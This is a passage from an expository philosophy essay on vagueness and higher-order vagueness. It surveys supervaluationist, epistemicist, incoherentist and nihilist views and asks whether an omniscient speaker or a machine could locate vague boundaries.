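Cobreros thinks that supervaluationists can also reject the rule if they change what they mean by truth. He calls a statement regionally true at a point if it is true at every point close to that one, and says that a valid argument must preserve regional truth. In the row of 100 shades, "shade 43 is blue" is regionally true at point 50, because it is true at points 45 to 55. "Shade 43 is definitely blue" is not, because it is false at point 47, so the rule fails. Cobreros also constructs a small model of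 a four-member series in which all the gap principles that Fara's proof needs are regionally true. One shade can be a borderline case at several levels at once, so the series does not run out of shades.

The drawback is that a statement can be true when the statement that it is true is not. Fara thought this impossible. Cobreros replies that "p" and "not definitely p" still cannot both be true, which makes the failure less shocking. But Wright's argument about "absolutely" raises the problem again. Whatever is absolutely true is absolutely absolutely true, so the kind of inference that Cobreros gave up is valid for this word. Anyone who claims it is absolutely true that the boundary of "absolutely blue" is also gradual faces a new sorites paradox. Cobreros can avoid the paradox by not claiming this, but then he has no explanation of why the boundary seems gradual.

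### Vague theories of vagueness

Keefe responds to the threat of hidden lines by arguing that supervaluationists need not describe their theory in precise language. "Admissible sharpening" is vague, so there is no precise set of admissible sharpenings and no precise point at which supertruth ends. Any further language we use to describe this vagueness is also vague, and so on indefinitely.

Rayo objects to replies of this kind in general. Suppose you want to know whether Harry has left a party, and I tell you that all the bald people have left. That answers your question if Harry is clearly bald, but if he is borderline bald, what I said may be true without helping you. Similarly, a theorist who says that a word has definite cases, borderline cases and definite non-cases, and adds that "definite" is vague, gives us no information about what happens where the definite cases end. Keefe may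 be right that no precise description exists, so the objection does not refute her. But her theory was supposed to explain how a row can run from blue to not blue without a sharp line, and it is uninformative about the place where that line would be.

Michael Tye uses three truth values: true, false and indefinite. To avoid sharp lines between them, he says that "true", "false" and "indefinite" are vaguely vague, meaning that it is indeterminate whether they have borderline cases. It is then also indeterminate whether every sentence has one of the three values. *Trivalent semantics and the vaguely vague* (Gross 2007) examines two of Keefe's objections. The first is that Tye's argument for this view assumes that every sentence has one of the three values. Gross thinks the argument doesn't need that assumption. The second is that the view is untenable, and Gross agrees, because Tye can no longer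 support the claims about validity that he needs. The usual way to show that an argument is valid in a three-valued logic is to check each value in turn, which doesn't establish validity if some sentences might have none of them.

### Doing without a hierarchy

Bobzien (2015), in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness is Higher-Order Vagueness*, defines a borderline case as one where even people with every advantage cannot tell whether the word applies. On her account, every borderline case is also a borderline borderline case, and so on at every level, while every clear case is clearly clear. The same cases are therefore borderline at every level, and she rejects the view that the borderline regions get ever narrower. It follows that nobody can tell that a case is borderline, so there are no clear borderline cases.

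Bobzien's account escapes Fara's proof, which needs shades that are definitely not definitely blue but still possible cases of blue. It also fits the experience that somebody always disputes a proposed borderline case. But Keefe (2015), in *Modelling higher-order vagueness*, objects that it fails to distinguish cases that people can tell apart. Near the red end of a row from red to orange, we may be unsure whether a patch is clearly red or borderline. Near the orange end, we may be unsure whether a patch is borderline or clearly orange. Nobody would confuse the two patches, yet on Bobzien's account both have the same status. In the version of her theory that uses classical logic, any finite row also still has a last clear shade. Bobzien explains why nobody can find this shade, much as epistemicists explain why nobody can find the last blue one.

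Wright thinks the whole hierarchy is an illusion. The hierarchy owes much of its appeal to Michael Dummett, who argued that inventing the word "eminence" for the cases between hills and mountains would not remove the vague border, because eminences would have vague borders with both. Wright agrees that inventing a word would not help, but for a different reason. He says borderline cases are ones where people fail to reach a stable opinion, not a third kind of thing between hills and mountains, so we have no settled concept for the new word to express. If "borderline" only reports how people react, it does not describe the land as "hill" does, so it makes no sense to look for a vague border between the hills and the borderline hills.

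Diana Raffman also doubts that higher-order vagueness is real. One of her reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that ordinary speakers do not talk about borderline borderline cases. That is weak evidence, because people do say they are not sure whether it is twilight yet, which amounts to the same thing. Wright's explanation does not remove this uncertainty either. Even if "borderline" describes people's reactions, it can be unclear whether people hesitate enough over a hill for it to count as borderline.

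Soames keeps higher-order vagueness but limits it to a single extra step. He thinks it is unclear which rules for "bald" belong to the language. Most speakers would call certain men bald, but a significant number would hesitate. Nobody can establish whether the rules make those men bald or leave their status open, so "determinately bald" is vague in a weak sense. Adding a second "determinately" changes nothing, because it applies the same rules to the same facts. However, Soames allows that we can define a word, "superdeterminately bald", that excludes all the doubtful men, and he accepts that it has a sharp boundary. If a man with no hair gains hairs one at a time, a single hair will at some point make him no longer superdeterminately bald.

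### Referring borderline cases to a person

A system told to refer borderline cases to a person and decide the rest still needs an exact test for when to refer, because it must either refer or decide each case. Suppose a camera system scores how likely labellers would be to call something a vehicle, refers anything scoring from 0.2 to 0.8, and decides the rest. It would send a hoverboard scoring 0.79 to a reviewer but fine the rider of one scoring 0.81. The designers have replaced one arbitrary line with two. Sending doubtful referrals to a second reviewer would add more lines.

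An arbitrary line can still be sensible. Rayo imagines a police line-up of 2,001 men whose hair counts rise in steps of 100, from none to 200,000. A dying witness has said only that the murderer is bald, and you have to decide whom to send home. That doesn't fix an exact cutoff, but you can try to send home enough men to help the police while keeping enough to avoid freeing the murderer. Some cutoffs are clearly foolish, even though any reason for stopping at one man is about as good a reason for stopping at his neighbour.

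A rule for referring cases can do better still if its designers put the lines among the clear cases. In the row of 100 shades, the borderline cases at point 50 are shades 46 to 55. Suppose a system calls shades 1 to 29 blue, calls shades 71 to 100 not blue, and refers everything in between. The line between shades 29 and 30 is arbitrary, but it affects only who decides, because both shades are clearly blue and a competent reviewer will call shade 30 blue. The drawback is that the reviewer sees 41 shades, of which only ten are borderline. The designers don't have to know where the borderline cases begin. They only have to choose shades that are well away from them, and at point 50, shade 29 is still blue with four "definitely"s in front.

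If Bobzien is right, a human labeller could not follow the instruction literally, because nobody can tell that a case is borderline. She could still refer whatever she felt unable to classify, but offering her that choice may change how she uses the other labels. Wright describes a child who sorts toy bricks into a red bin and a blue bin, putting many purplish bricks into one or the other. Given a third bin for purple, he would move some of them. So if designers set their lines using yes-or-no labels, the lines may be in the wrong place for people who can also answer "refer".

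A wide band also does little for unforeseen cases, which a program may score so high that they never reach the reviewer.

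## Views on which vague words are empty or inconsistent

Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists all assume that some things are blue and some people are tall. Their problem is where "blue" and "tall" stop applying. A few philosophers reject or weaken that assumption. Some conclude from the sorites paradox that vague words apply to nothing. Others think that no sentence containing a vague word is strictly true, or that the rules for using such words are inconsistent.

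### No tables and no people

Unger, in *Why There Are No People*, begins by inventing a word. He points to an oddly shaped object, calls it a "nacknick" and gives two instructions. Anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but some things differ so much in shape that they are not nacknicks. He then argues:

1. The word "nacknick" is inconsistent.
2. If "nacknick" is inconsistent, so is "person".
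3. If "person" is inconsistent, there are no people.
4. So there are no people.

The first premise follows from the instructions. A billion tiny changes of shape could turn the original object into something that is not a nacknick. The first instruction implies that every object along the way is a nacknick, so the last one both is and is not a nacknick.

To support the second premise, Unger imagines removing a person's cells one at a time, with machines giving the remaining cells every possible help. Removing one cell never seems to turn a person into something that isn't a person, so there should still be a person when three cells are left. But everyone agrees that ten cells are too few. As for the third premise, an inconsistent expression is true of nothing. People could agree to call sweet yellow tomatoes "perfectly square triangles", and might find the phrase useful, but no tomato would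 be a perfectly square triangle.

The second premise is the easiest to resist. Unger claims that only a kind of miracle could save ordinary things from sorites arguments, but *Nostalgia for the ordinary* (1979) replies that it is enough to hold that some statements have no truth value. Unger objects that a word either applies to a thing or does not, which leaves no room for borderline cases. But supervaluationists accept that "either … or" sentence and still leave some cases unsettled.

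Samuel Wheeler reached a similar conclusion in 1975 by a different route. Wheeler (2014), in *Davidsonian Innocuous Epistemicism*, looks back on the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If there are tables, they form a kind with its own nature, which everything either has or lacks.
2. The strictest laws of nature concern tiny particles, so the nature of a table would have to derive from the natures of its particles.
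3. If we take a table apart particle by particle, no law marks the point where it stops being a table.
4. So there are no tables.

*Nostalgia for the ordinary* replies that if real kinds have to meet such a high standard, we have no good reason to think that tables must form a real kind to exist. Wheeler now rejects the second premise. He thinks people divide the world into objects much as they divide distances into units. A distance measured in metres also has a length in feet, and similarly, tables can exist even though particles do. He holds that everything either is a chair or is not, although past use of "chair" does not fix a single way of extending the word to new cases.

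*The Ontology of Physical Objects* (1990) raises the possibility that the things we were trying to talk about with the words "stone" and "person" exist even if those words apply to nothing. Sorites arguments would then reveal a fault in language rather than show that those things don't exist.

### Close enough to true

Braun and Sider (2007), in *Vague, So Untrue*, also blame language. They compare vague words with ambiguous ones such as "bat", which can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Their argument is:

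1. A sentence is true or false only if it has exactly one meaning.
2. The facts that fix meaning, such as how people use "bald", leave many precise properties as equally good candidates.
3. Context rarely, if ever, reduces the candidates to one.
4. So sentences containing "bald" are rarely, if ever, true or false.

This applies even to "A man with no hairs on his head is bald" and "If five stones are a heap, then five stones are a heap." Supervaluationists can accept the second and third premises, but they reject the first, since they count a sentence as true if it is true on every candidate meaning.

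Braun and Sider call a sentence's precise candidates its legitimate disambiguations, and they call the sentence approximately true if all of these are true. For "bluege", the legitimate disambiguations correspond to the ten sharpenings, so "If shade 5 is bluege, so is shade 3" is approximately true. Speakers normally ignore vagueness and treat approximately true sentences as true. This is harmless because the differences between the candidates rarely matter. Speakers can't do the same with "Shade 5 is bluege", because it is true on some candidates and false on others.

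Approximate truth therefore works like supertruth, and nearly all the same everyday assertions are acceptable on both theories. The theories differ on "There is a last bluege shade," which supervaluationists call true and Braun and Sider call only approximately true. Braun and Sider add that people are right not to assert it, because it prompts the question "Which one?" and so makes the vagueness hard to ignore.

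They test this explanation with a story about James Bond. His captor will have a bull gore him if he draws a red card, and will make him drink poison if he draws a pink one. Bond is a skilled bullfighter and has an antidote. He draws a card on the border between red and pink and is relieved, reasoning that the card is red or pink and he will survive either way. His reasoning sounds reasonable until someone asks how the captor will decide which colour the card is.

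Beall, in *Vague Intensions*, doubts that rules about what to assert can solve the problem, because the conflict between tolerance and usefulness may return in those rules. He suggests that the truly vague word "tall" is true of nothing, but that it supplies material for a sharp word that sounds the same, which we use in everyday life. He leaves open whether epistemicists, supervaluationists or contextualists describe the sharp word correctly, so his proposal does not help anyone decide whether a man of 180 cm is tall.

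### Inconsistent rules

Eklund, in *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox*, agrees with Unger that something inconsistent governs vague words, but denies that this makes them empty. His argument is:

1. Part of being competent with "tall" is being disposed to accept that some differences in height are too small ever to matter, while some larger ones do matter.
2. These principles cannot all be true, because small differences add up to large ones.
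3. A word can refer to whatever comes closest to making its principles true, provided that it comes close enough.
4. So "tall" can apply to some people and not to others, even though its principles are inconsistent.

The third premise comes from David Lewis, who held that a scientific term from a false theory can still refer to whatever best fits the theory. Eklund sees no reason to treat an inconsistent theory differently.

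Eklund imagines a worker in a paint shop who has to put clearly red paint in one corner and clearly yellow paint in the other, and to keep any two sufficiently similar jars together. If the shop has enough shades, nobody can follow all these instructions. The worker will keep moving jars back and forth, much as people change their minds about the shades in a sorites series. Eklund also uses the inconsistency of a vague word's principles to explain why every theory of vagueness seems to imply an unbelievable line somewhere. No extension can satisfy all the principles, so even the best one will violate something that competent speakers are disposed to accept.

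Several extensions may come equally close. Each has a sharp boundary, so Eklund can accept the epistemicist's claim that sharp boundaries are unavoidable without believing that our use of "tall" makes one boundary correct. His account also distinguishes vagueness from mere gaps. He defines "nice" so that numbers below 13 are nice and numbers above 15 are not, but says the word is not vague, although the definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. By the same standard, the designers' stipulations would not be enough to make "bluege" vague.

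One objection is that philosophers who know the sorites paradox reject the tolerance principle but still understand "tall". Eklund (2007), in *Meaning-Constitutivity*, replies with the example of someone who tries to obey instructions that turn out to be subtly inconsistent. She can show that she is still trying by hesitating, or by doing whatever seems closest to what the instructor intended. Eklund is more worried about why such peculiar principles govern so many words in every language. He argues that theories with a simpler explanation of why vagueness is so common are too simple to describe it correctly. Even if he is right, his argument does not explain how the principles became so widespread.

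### Words without extensions

Teller, whose 2024 paper rejects Williamson's arguments for bivalence, also describes how words can work without extensions. In his view, speakers have open-ended methods for applying words, and they can call a barn red without detecting a precise property that "red" stands for. They classify some things by their likeness to familiar examples, others by their function, as with knives and chairs, and others by the sensations or emotions they cause. In hard cases speakers use their discretion, and two of them can disagree without either making a mistake.

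These methods do not determine a set of red things. Teller also denies that there is a set of cases in which speakers have no discretion, because the range of hard cases changes with the circumstances. In extreme enough circumstances, it is unclear whether people are still using the same word with the same meaning. This argument fits Waismann's giant cat well, but it is less convincing for a fixed row of shades that particular people see in steady light. Nothing extreme happens there, and one can still ask for which shades those people have no discretion.

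Linguists often treat "red" as standing for a property with an exact extension. Teller compares this to a physicist's simple law of friction, which is useful even though it ignores the behavior of atoms. The simplification helps explain how the meanings of words combine in a sentence, and it causes trouble only if people take it literally. He treats truth in the same way. Strictly speaking, he holds, no vague statement is true, but in the everyday sense a statement is true if it works as well as a strictly true one for any purpose that might reasonably come up.

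This everyday standard is looser than approximate truth. Braun and Sider mention a jar of 256,292 pennies. "There are 256,291 pennies in the jar" is not approximately true in their sense, but it would probably be good enough for any purpose Teller has in mind.

### Do these views refute themselves?

If there are no people, nobody wrote Unger's paper and nobody can understand it. Unger admits the paradox but denies that it justifies our ordinary beliefs. He imagines a society that teaches children the rule that anything slightly different from a stone is also a stone, and similar rules for "person" and "thinking". A critic who called these words inconsistent would be right, even though he would have to use them to say so. The example shows that a language can be inconsistent even if saying so is paradoxical, but it does not give Unger a way to state his own view consistently.

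Braun and Sider have a milder version of the problem. "Legitimate disambiguation" is vague, so by their own standard every sentence in their paper is untrue. They reply that the sentences are approximately true and that no one achieves more. If someone objects that this reply is also vague, they defend it in the same way.

Braun and Sider's claim that "Snow is white" is not true causes more difficulty. In everyday talk, each sentence expresses one proposition. If we make "expresses" precise in a way that respects this, "Snow is white" expresses a single true proposition, so the claim that it is not true is approximately false. Braun and Sider respond that once people attend to a sentence's vagueness, "expresses" then relates the sentence to many propositions. This makes their view consistent, but only by letting "expresses" shift its meaning whenever they state the theory.

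### How people still understand each other

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists think that the sorites argument contains a mistake, partly because people use vague words successfully every day. Unger answers this point by comparing people to rats. A rat that has learned to press a bar when it sees a triangle will also respond to slightly rounded triangles, but less as the shape changes further. He thinks people respond to words in a similar way, and that different people's responses agree closely for cases near the original examples but differ for cases further away.

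Suppose a decorator tells Unger to buy a nacknick, and he and a friend disagree about whether an object in a shop is one. Unger can point out that it is similar to things they both call nacknicks, and his friend can reply that they have to stop somewhere. If the friend is an architect and Unger doesn't care much about the answer, Unger may give way. Neither has to give up a truth. Unger offers this only as the beginning of an explanation, but he adds that "nacknick" is plainly both useful and inconsistent, so the usefulness of "person" does not show that it is consistent.

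Eklund replies that anyone who says vague words are empty will still want to separate the sentences people may properly assert from the rest. If a theory can do this, he asks, why not use it as a theory of truth? Braun and Sider would answer that truth has features that approximate truth lacks. For example, an "or" sentence is true only if one of its halves is true, but "the card is red or pink" can be approximately true when neither half is. The dispute is then mostly about the word "true", since both sides can agree about which everyday statements are acceptable.

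### What to do with a new case

If "person" never applied to anything, there is no established application to extend to a new case. The strictly correct answer to "Is this a person?" would always be no, which would not help anyone decide how to treat a patient or a new kind of creature. The remaining options are to serve the purposes for which people use the word or to replace it. For instance, a park keeper could ask whether a hoverboard endangers pedestrians instead of whether it is a vehicle. On Teller's account, she could keep the word "vehicle" and use her discretion in applying it, with pedestrians' safety in mind.

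Unger thinks the hardest problem his view raises is how to replace vague words with precise ones. He imagines removing millions of neurons from someone in two ways. The first leaves a being that is more intelligent and better able to enjoy pleasure, and the second leaves a being that is more sympathetic and more sensitive to some kinds of pain. Our use of "person" gives us no reason to favour either being, but we might have to choose between them to define a precise replacement. That choice should reflect somebody's interests, but on Unger's view there are no people to have interests.

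The replacement may still be open to sorites arguments. Grim, in *What Won't Escape Sorites Arguments*, disputes the common belief that they are fairly easy to avoid. Wheeler adds that people often reject each other's attempts at precision. For example, political theorists who disagree about the limits of property rights rarely accept each other's definitions of "has a right to".

Braun and Sider would ask whether all the legitimate disambiguations agree about the new case. For Waismann's radiating metal, it is unclear which precise meanings of "gold" are legitimate, and supervaluationists have the same difficulty with admissible sharpenings.

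Eklund's account suggests that a new case can expose a conflict between principles that had always seemed compatible. The tolerance principle leads to contradiction in any long enough series of familiar cases, but the principles people accepted about who is a child's mother conflicted only when one woman provided the egg and another gave birth.

Someone who wants to remain faithful to the word "mother" could then, like the person with inconsistent instructions, admit her uncertainty or look for the answer that best fits the principles. That depends on how much weight each principle has, and nobody had needed to weigh them while they all led to the same answer.

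## What a speaker who knew all the other facts would answer

Braun and Sider call an expression vague if a speaker who knows all the relevant facts can still be unclear about whether it applies. Many people take such unclarity as a sign that there is nothing left to know. According to *What makes it a heap?*, much of the resistance to epistemicism comes from the idea that anyone who knew all the truths of natural science could work out every other truth. On that assumption, if complete knowledge of the grains does not reveal whether a pile is a heap, there is no hidden fact about whether it is one. Williamson designed a thought experiment that uses such a well-informed speaker to argue against his opponents.

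### A line-up of omniscient speakers

Imagine several people who know everything relevant and are cooperative, meaning that they do what you ask. They stand in front of a pile of sand, and you tell each of them to say "yes" if and only if the pile is a heap. In a simplified version that Dorr sets out, the argument runs:

1. Each speaker knows everything relevant and wants to do as you asked.
2. So each speaker says "yes" if and only if the pile is a heap.
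3. If one of them says "yes", the pile is a heap, and so the others say "yes" too.
4. So either all of them say "yes" or none of them does.

Suppose we remove the grains one at a time and repeat the instruction after each removal. All the speakers say "yes" at the start, and none does when a single grain is left. Given line 4, they must all stop at the same moment, which seems to reveal a boundary.

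Dorr rejects the step to line 2. Suppose you show Anna and Ben shade 5 and tell them to say "yes" if and only if it is bluege. Anna says "yes" and Ben says nothing. On sharpenings 5 to 9, the shade is bluege, so Anna did as you asked and Ben did not. On sharpenings 0 to 4, it is not bluege, so only Ben did as you asked. A supervaluationist can agree that exactly one of them obeyed and add that it is unsettled which. Neither has definitely disobeyed, so their willingness to cooperate gives us no reason to expect the same answer from both.

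A speaker might do better by mumbling. In *Vagueness and the mind of God*, Hawthorne (2005) argues that a supervaluationist should expect an omniscient speaker's "yes" to turn gradually into something that is not a "yes" as she goes through a sorites series, so that she never stops at a definite point. For this to count as obeying, the mumble must be a "yes" on exactly those sharpenings on which the pile is a heap. Dorr sees nothing in the meanings of "says 'yes'" and "heap" that would connect them in this way. A speaker who knows that the pile is borderline could also say so, which would be more helpful than a mumble.

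Another way to save the argument is to make obedience part of the definition of "cooperative". Dorr considers stipulating that a cooperative speaker behaves as if her only desire were to say "yes" if and only if the pile is a heap. An omniscient speaker with that desire would surely satisfy it, so line 2 holds and all cooperative speakers agree. But it then becomes indeterminate who is cooperative. In the example, Anna is cooperative on sharpenings 5 to 9 and Ben on the others. To learn what the cooperative speakers say about shade 5, you would first have to settle whether it is bluege. An epistemicist will insist that one of the two really did obey, but that claim relies on epistemicism, which the argument was supposed to support.

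In Williamson's version, the speakers say "yes" if and only if it is mandatory to apply the word "heap". Dorr thinks this change in the instruction makes no important difference. It may help the speakers agree about an invented word. The designers' stipulations require a "yes" only for the shades at the blue end, so everyone would fall silent at shade 1. Their silence would show where the rules stop requiring a verdict, but not where the shades stop being bluege. For "heap", nobody has stipulated when applying the word is mandatory, so "mandatory" has borderline cases too, and the speakers can again differ without definitely disobeying the instruction.

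### Declining to answer without being ignorant

People asked a borderline question usually avoid both "yes" and "no". Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, argues that they would do so even if they knew all the relevant facts. His example is whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. Our reluctance to answer this differs from our reluctance to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy.

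Dorr explains this reluctance with a tiny language. Two people search a jungle separately for fruit trees, and they can only hoot or yelp. A hoot makes the listener think it more likely that the tree has a lot of fruit, and a yelp makes him think it less likely. His confidence varies smoothly from one number of fruit to the next, so neither noise has a cut-off. If the finder stays silent, her partner will not know that she has found a tree, so she has to choose a noise even when either might mislead him.

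Now suppose her partner can see that she has found a tree, but not how much fruit is on it. She can now stay silent, and he comes to treat silence as a sign of a middling tree. So when she finds a tree with 65 fruit, she has a good reason to stay silent, even though she has counted them all.

The same reasoning applies to the glass. A woman can see that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full, and a man who cannot see it asks her about it. If he asks whether it is at least 65 per cent full, she should say "I don't know." If he asks whether it is pretty full, "I don't know" would mislead him into thinking she cannot see the glass very well. "Sort of" or "about two-thirds" would be better. Even an examiner who can see the glass expects her to answer as if she were informing someone, so a flat "yes" would make him doubt her eyesight or her English.

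A plain "yes" can also mislead when there is no indeterminacy. If a glass contains a few drops of water and someone asks whether there is water in it, "yes" suggests more than a few drops. Dorr says this "yes" is misleading but breaks no convention of English, while "no" would break one. For the two-thirds-full glass, the conventions treat "yes" and "no" alike, and he is inclined to think they permit both. His evidence is that "Yes, it's about two-thirds full" and "No, it's about two-thirds full" both sound more or less acceptable.

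An epistemicist can accept most of this. A speaker may have good reasons not to say "yes" or "no" even if one of them is correct, so her refusal does not show that there is no hidden fact. Dorr therefore needs a separate argument against the ignorance that epistemicists believe in:

1. The glass is either pretty full or not pretty full.
2. If nobody can know the answer in a borderline case, then the glass is pretty full or it isn't, but no human being can know which.
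3. That conclusion is deeply contrary to common sense.
4. So we should not accept that nobody can know the answer in a borderline case.

Most people who dislike the conclusion would reject line 1. Dorr defends it by arguing that "either … or" sentences about borderline cases are true but awkward to assert, because they prompt the question "Which?" Suppose scientists examine a dead alien's eyes and conclude that the aliens' sun must be red or orange. Their conclusion sounds fine, because they can answer "Which?" with "We don't know."

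Dorr has a reply to the earlier argument from excluded middle to ignorance. That argument has the premise that we do not know that shade 5 is bluege and do not know that it is not. Dorr thinks it can be indeterminate whether we know. One way to picture this is that, on the sharpenings that make the shade bluege, a fully informed viewer knows that it is, and on the others she knows that it is not. This avoids the conclusion that she is ignorant, but Dorr must then say that someone may know the answer to a question that she can only answer with "sort of".

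In *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, Williams (2025) shows how hard it is to say what an ideally placed judge knows. Suppose it is borderline whether his curtains look red to him, and he is sober, unhurried and in good light. It seems that if they looked red to him, he could know that they did, and if they didn't, he could know that they didn't. But if nobody can know either way in a borderline case, then the curtains neither look red to him nor fail to look red to him, which is a contradiction.

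Wright, like Dorr, solves the puzzle by no longer claiming that borderline cases rule out knowledge. A tentative opinion about the curtains might be knowledge, even though the person who holds it should tolerate the opposite opinion. Williams replies that the puzzle returns if we replace "knowledge" with "confident knowledge", which borderline cases do seem to rule out. He suggests that even an omniscient deity might not always be able to know confidently that the curtains look red to him when they do. An epistemicist can avoid the puzzle more easily because he never accepted that good conditions guarantee knowledge.

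### Whether a machine could find the boundary

If epistemicists are right, borderline questions have correct answers that a better-informed judge could look for. Williamson says he has no special reason to assert or deny that a being with unimaginably greater cognitive powers could know whether a borderline thin person is thin. Kerr and Scharp (2022), in *The End of Vagueness*, take this to mean that the boundary is unknowable only because of the limits of human technology, just as other solar systems are unreachable. They imagine an app called the Ultimate Dictionary, which tells you that a wall is lavender when you point your phone at it and ask whether it is mauve.

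The app would have to remedy both kinds of ignorance that *Locating Vagueness* finds in Williamson's account: ignorance of how people use a word and of how that use determines what the word applies to.

More data would reduce our ignorance of how people use words. Kerr and Scharp point to the vast amount of information technology companies collect about what people say and do. No record includes what people would have said about things they never encountered, but a machine could predict their answers, and researchers could check some of the predictions by asking them.

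Knowing all the facts about how people use a word is different from knowing how that use fixes the word's boundary. Williamson says of meaning and use that "there is no algorithm for calculating the former from the latter". He denies that a word stops applying where speakers stop being unanimous, or where those who apply it stop being a majority. Suppose 95 per cent of speakers call shade 2 bluege, 80 per cent call shade 3 bluege, 60 per cent shade 4 and 45 per cent shade 5. A machine that follows the majority will put the boundary after shade 4, and one that requires 90 per cent agreement will put it after shade 2. Testing both machines on new speakers would not show which boundary is correct, because it would only check the percentages, which are the same for both.

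Kerr and Scharp reply that linguists already know how use determines meaning. They say the relevant evidence is limited and includes speakers' judgements about which sentences follow from which. For example, speakers accept that if a man buttered the bread in the kitchen at midnight, he buttered it in the kitchen. Linguists use such judgements to build theories that assign an exact extension to each word.

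This evidence is too weak to locate the boundary. Speakers of the invented language accept that any shade bluer than a bluege shade is also bluege, but that is true on all ten sharpenings. A linguist can choose one of them to complete a theory without evidence that it is the right one. Kerr and Scharp consider a similar objection and answer that the burden of proof is on the epistemicist. They may have shown that the epistemicist has not proved the boundary unknowable, but they have not described a way to find it.

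Their example of a plant has the same weakness. Experts know the plant's genetics and biochemistry but cannot tell whether it is an orchid. A program trained on experts' earlier classifications predicts that it is one. Kerr and Scharp say that "orchid" has become less vague, but they stipulate from the start that the plant is an orchid. Without that stipulation, the experts could not check the prediction against the plant's genetics, which they already know, or against their own verdict, since they have not reached one.

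### Being right without luck

A machine might place the boundary correctly and still not know where it is. Williamson holds that a judgement is knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. In notes on Williamson, Dorr asks, but does not answer, whether we really lack any way of forming beliefs that would avoid error in all the relevant situations.

*The omniscient speaker puzzle* (Domosławski 2024) takes an example from Adam Sennet. Barney knows how everyone in his community uses the word "rich" and how that use fixes its meaning. Whenever someone speaks in a way that would move the cut-off for being rich, he arranges for someone else to speak in a way that offsets it, so the cut-off stays at $40,000. Jessica, who knows nothing about this, correctly guesses that the cut-off is $40,000. The cut-off could not easily have been different, yet she does not seem to know where it is.

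Domosławski says that a true belief can be lucky in two ways. Suppose someone looks at a tree and correctly guesses that it has 10,000 leaves. The tree could easily have had one more leaf, and she could easily have guessed 10,001. Barney removes only the first kind of luck, because Jessica could still have guessed differently. If Barney announced the cut-off, other people could learn it from him, because he is a reliable source.

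Domosławski does not discuss machines, but his distinction suggests what one would need to know the cut-off for "rich". A machine that continually updated its record of how people use the word could adjust its verdict whenever the cut-off moved, which would protect it from the first kind of luck. It would also need the right rule for calculating the cut-off, and its designers must not have chosen that rule by luck. If ten machines had the same data but different rules, only one of them correct, the machine with the correct rule might be right in every similar situation, so on Williamson's account nothing obvious prevents it from knowing the cut-off. But we could as easily have trusted one of the other nine, so its answer would not give us knowledge. As far as Williamson's account goes, then, a machine could know the cut-off and be unable to show anyone that it did.

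Kerr and Scharp think people will accept an app's verdicts only if it can explain them. An explanation could reveal the examples and rule the app relied on, but people would still need a reason to think the rule was correct. And if nothing about how people use a word singles out one boundary, no rule based on use would be enough.

A popular app could also create a boundary. If everyone deferred to it about "mauve", their use of the word would gradually come to match the app's answers. The app would be right about what "mauve" then meant, but it would not have discovered where the boundary was before. In an unforeseen case, such as whether Waismann's radiating metal is gold, a machine might correctly predict that people would be evenly divided. Publishing an answer might end the division, but the prediction alone does not support either answer.

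Kerr and Scharp find it plausible that some borderline cases have answers we haven't discovered yet, while in others our use of the word, or the world itself, leaves the answer undetermined. They do not claim that technology will settle every case.

### What the question asks for

Suppose someone points to the two-thirds-full glass and says, "Tell me whether this is pretty full." An epistemicist holds that this question has an answer people cannot know, and that the honest reply is "I don't know." Dorr is right that this reply would normally suggest poor eyesight, but an epistemicist can prevent the misunderstanding by adding how full the glass is.

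A supervaluationist who identifies truth with supertruth thinks neither "yes" nor "no" is a true answer to the question, so the best reply is to say that the case is borderline or to give the water level. A degree theorist can say "sort of" and mean it literally. For Soames and MacFarlane, the question is closer to an invitation to decide what to count as pretty full, and a speaker who says "yes" is proposing a decision that the other person can reject.

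All of them can recommend "It's about two-thirds full," which gives the questioner the fact he lacks. A form that accepts only "yes" or "no" rules out that reply, so the respondent is in the same position as the first fruit-hunter, who had to hoot or yelp.

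## Choosing an action when the facts are unknown and when there is no fact

The best answer to a question about a glass may be "It's about two-thirds full," but people often have to act on borderline cases as well as describe them. In an example from Williams, you said something to Mary at a party about voting for her as party president, but you now think Fred's policies are much better. You remember exactly what you said and how much you had drunk, but what you said is a borderline case of a promise. Assuming that people must always keep their promises, you ought to vote for Mary if you promised and for Fred if you didn't. Learning more about what happened at the party won't help you choose.

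A standard method for choosing when the facts are unknown is to pick the act with the highest expected value. To calculate an act's expected value, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Epistemicists can use this method for borderline cases, such as a borderline promise, because they think there is an unknown fact about whether you promised. Anyone who thinks there is no such fact has to say what, if anything, takes the place of the probabilities.

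### Two borderline blue objects

Williams compares several theories by imagining a bower bird that cares only about how many blue things there are. At the start there are N blue things and no borderline ones. The bird can peck right, which adds one clearly blue object, or peck left, which adds two borderline blue ones. Pecking right gives a value of N + 1. The value of pecking left depends on the theory:

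| Theory | Value of pecking left | Better than pecking right? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, with credence c that both objects are blue | N + 2c (expected) | Only if c is above 0.5 |
| Degree theory, each object blue to degree 0.6 | N + 1.2 | Yes |
| Degree theory, each object blue to degree 0.4 | N + 0.8 | No |
| Gap theory | N | No |
| Glut theory | N + 2 | Yes |

Epistemicists get their figure by assuming that the two objects are exactly the same shade, so either both are blue or neither is. Gap theorists think borderline statements are neither true nor false, so a bird that counts only what is truly blue gains nothing. Glut theorists, such as Graham Priest and Dominic Hyde, think borderline statements are both true and false, so it is true that both objects are blue. Degree theorists add up the degrees to which things are blue, and they get the same total here whether they use fuzzy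 rules or count sharpenings.

An epistemicist with a credence of 0.6 expects N + 1.2 from pecking left, the same value the degree theorist assigns it. But the epistemicist treats pecking left as a gamble, with a 60 per cent chance of N + 2 and a 40 per cent chance of N, while the degree theorist treats N + 1.2 as certain. Suppose that no mate will visit a bower worth less than N + 1. The epistemicist will recommend pecking right, because pecking left might leave the bird with only N. The degree theorist will recommend pecking left, because both acts meet the threshold and pecking left yields more. If a mate requires at least N + 1.5, the epistemicist will recommend pecking left because only that act might yield enough, while the degree theorist will say that neither act can.

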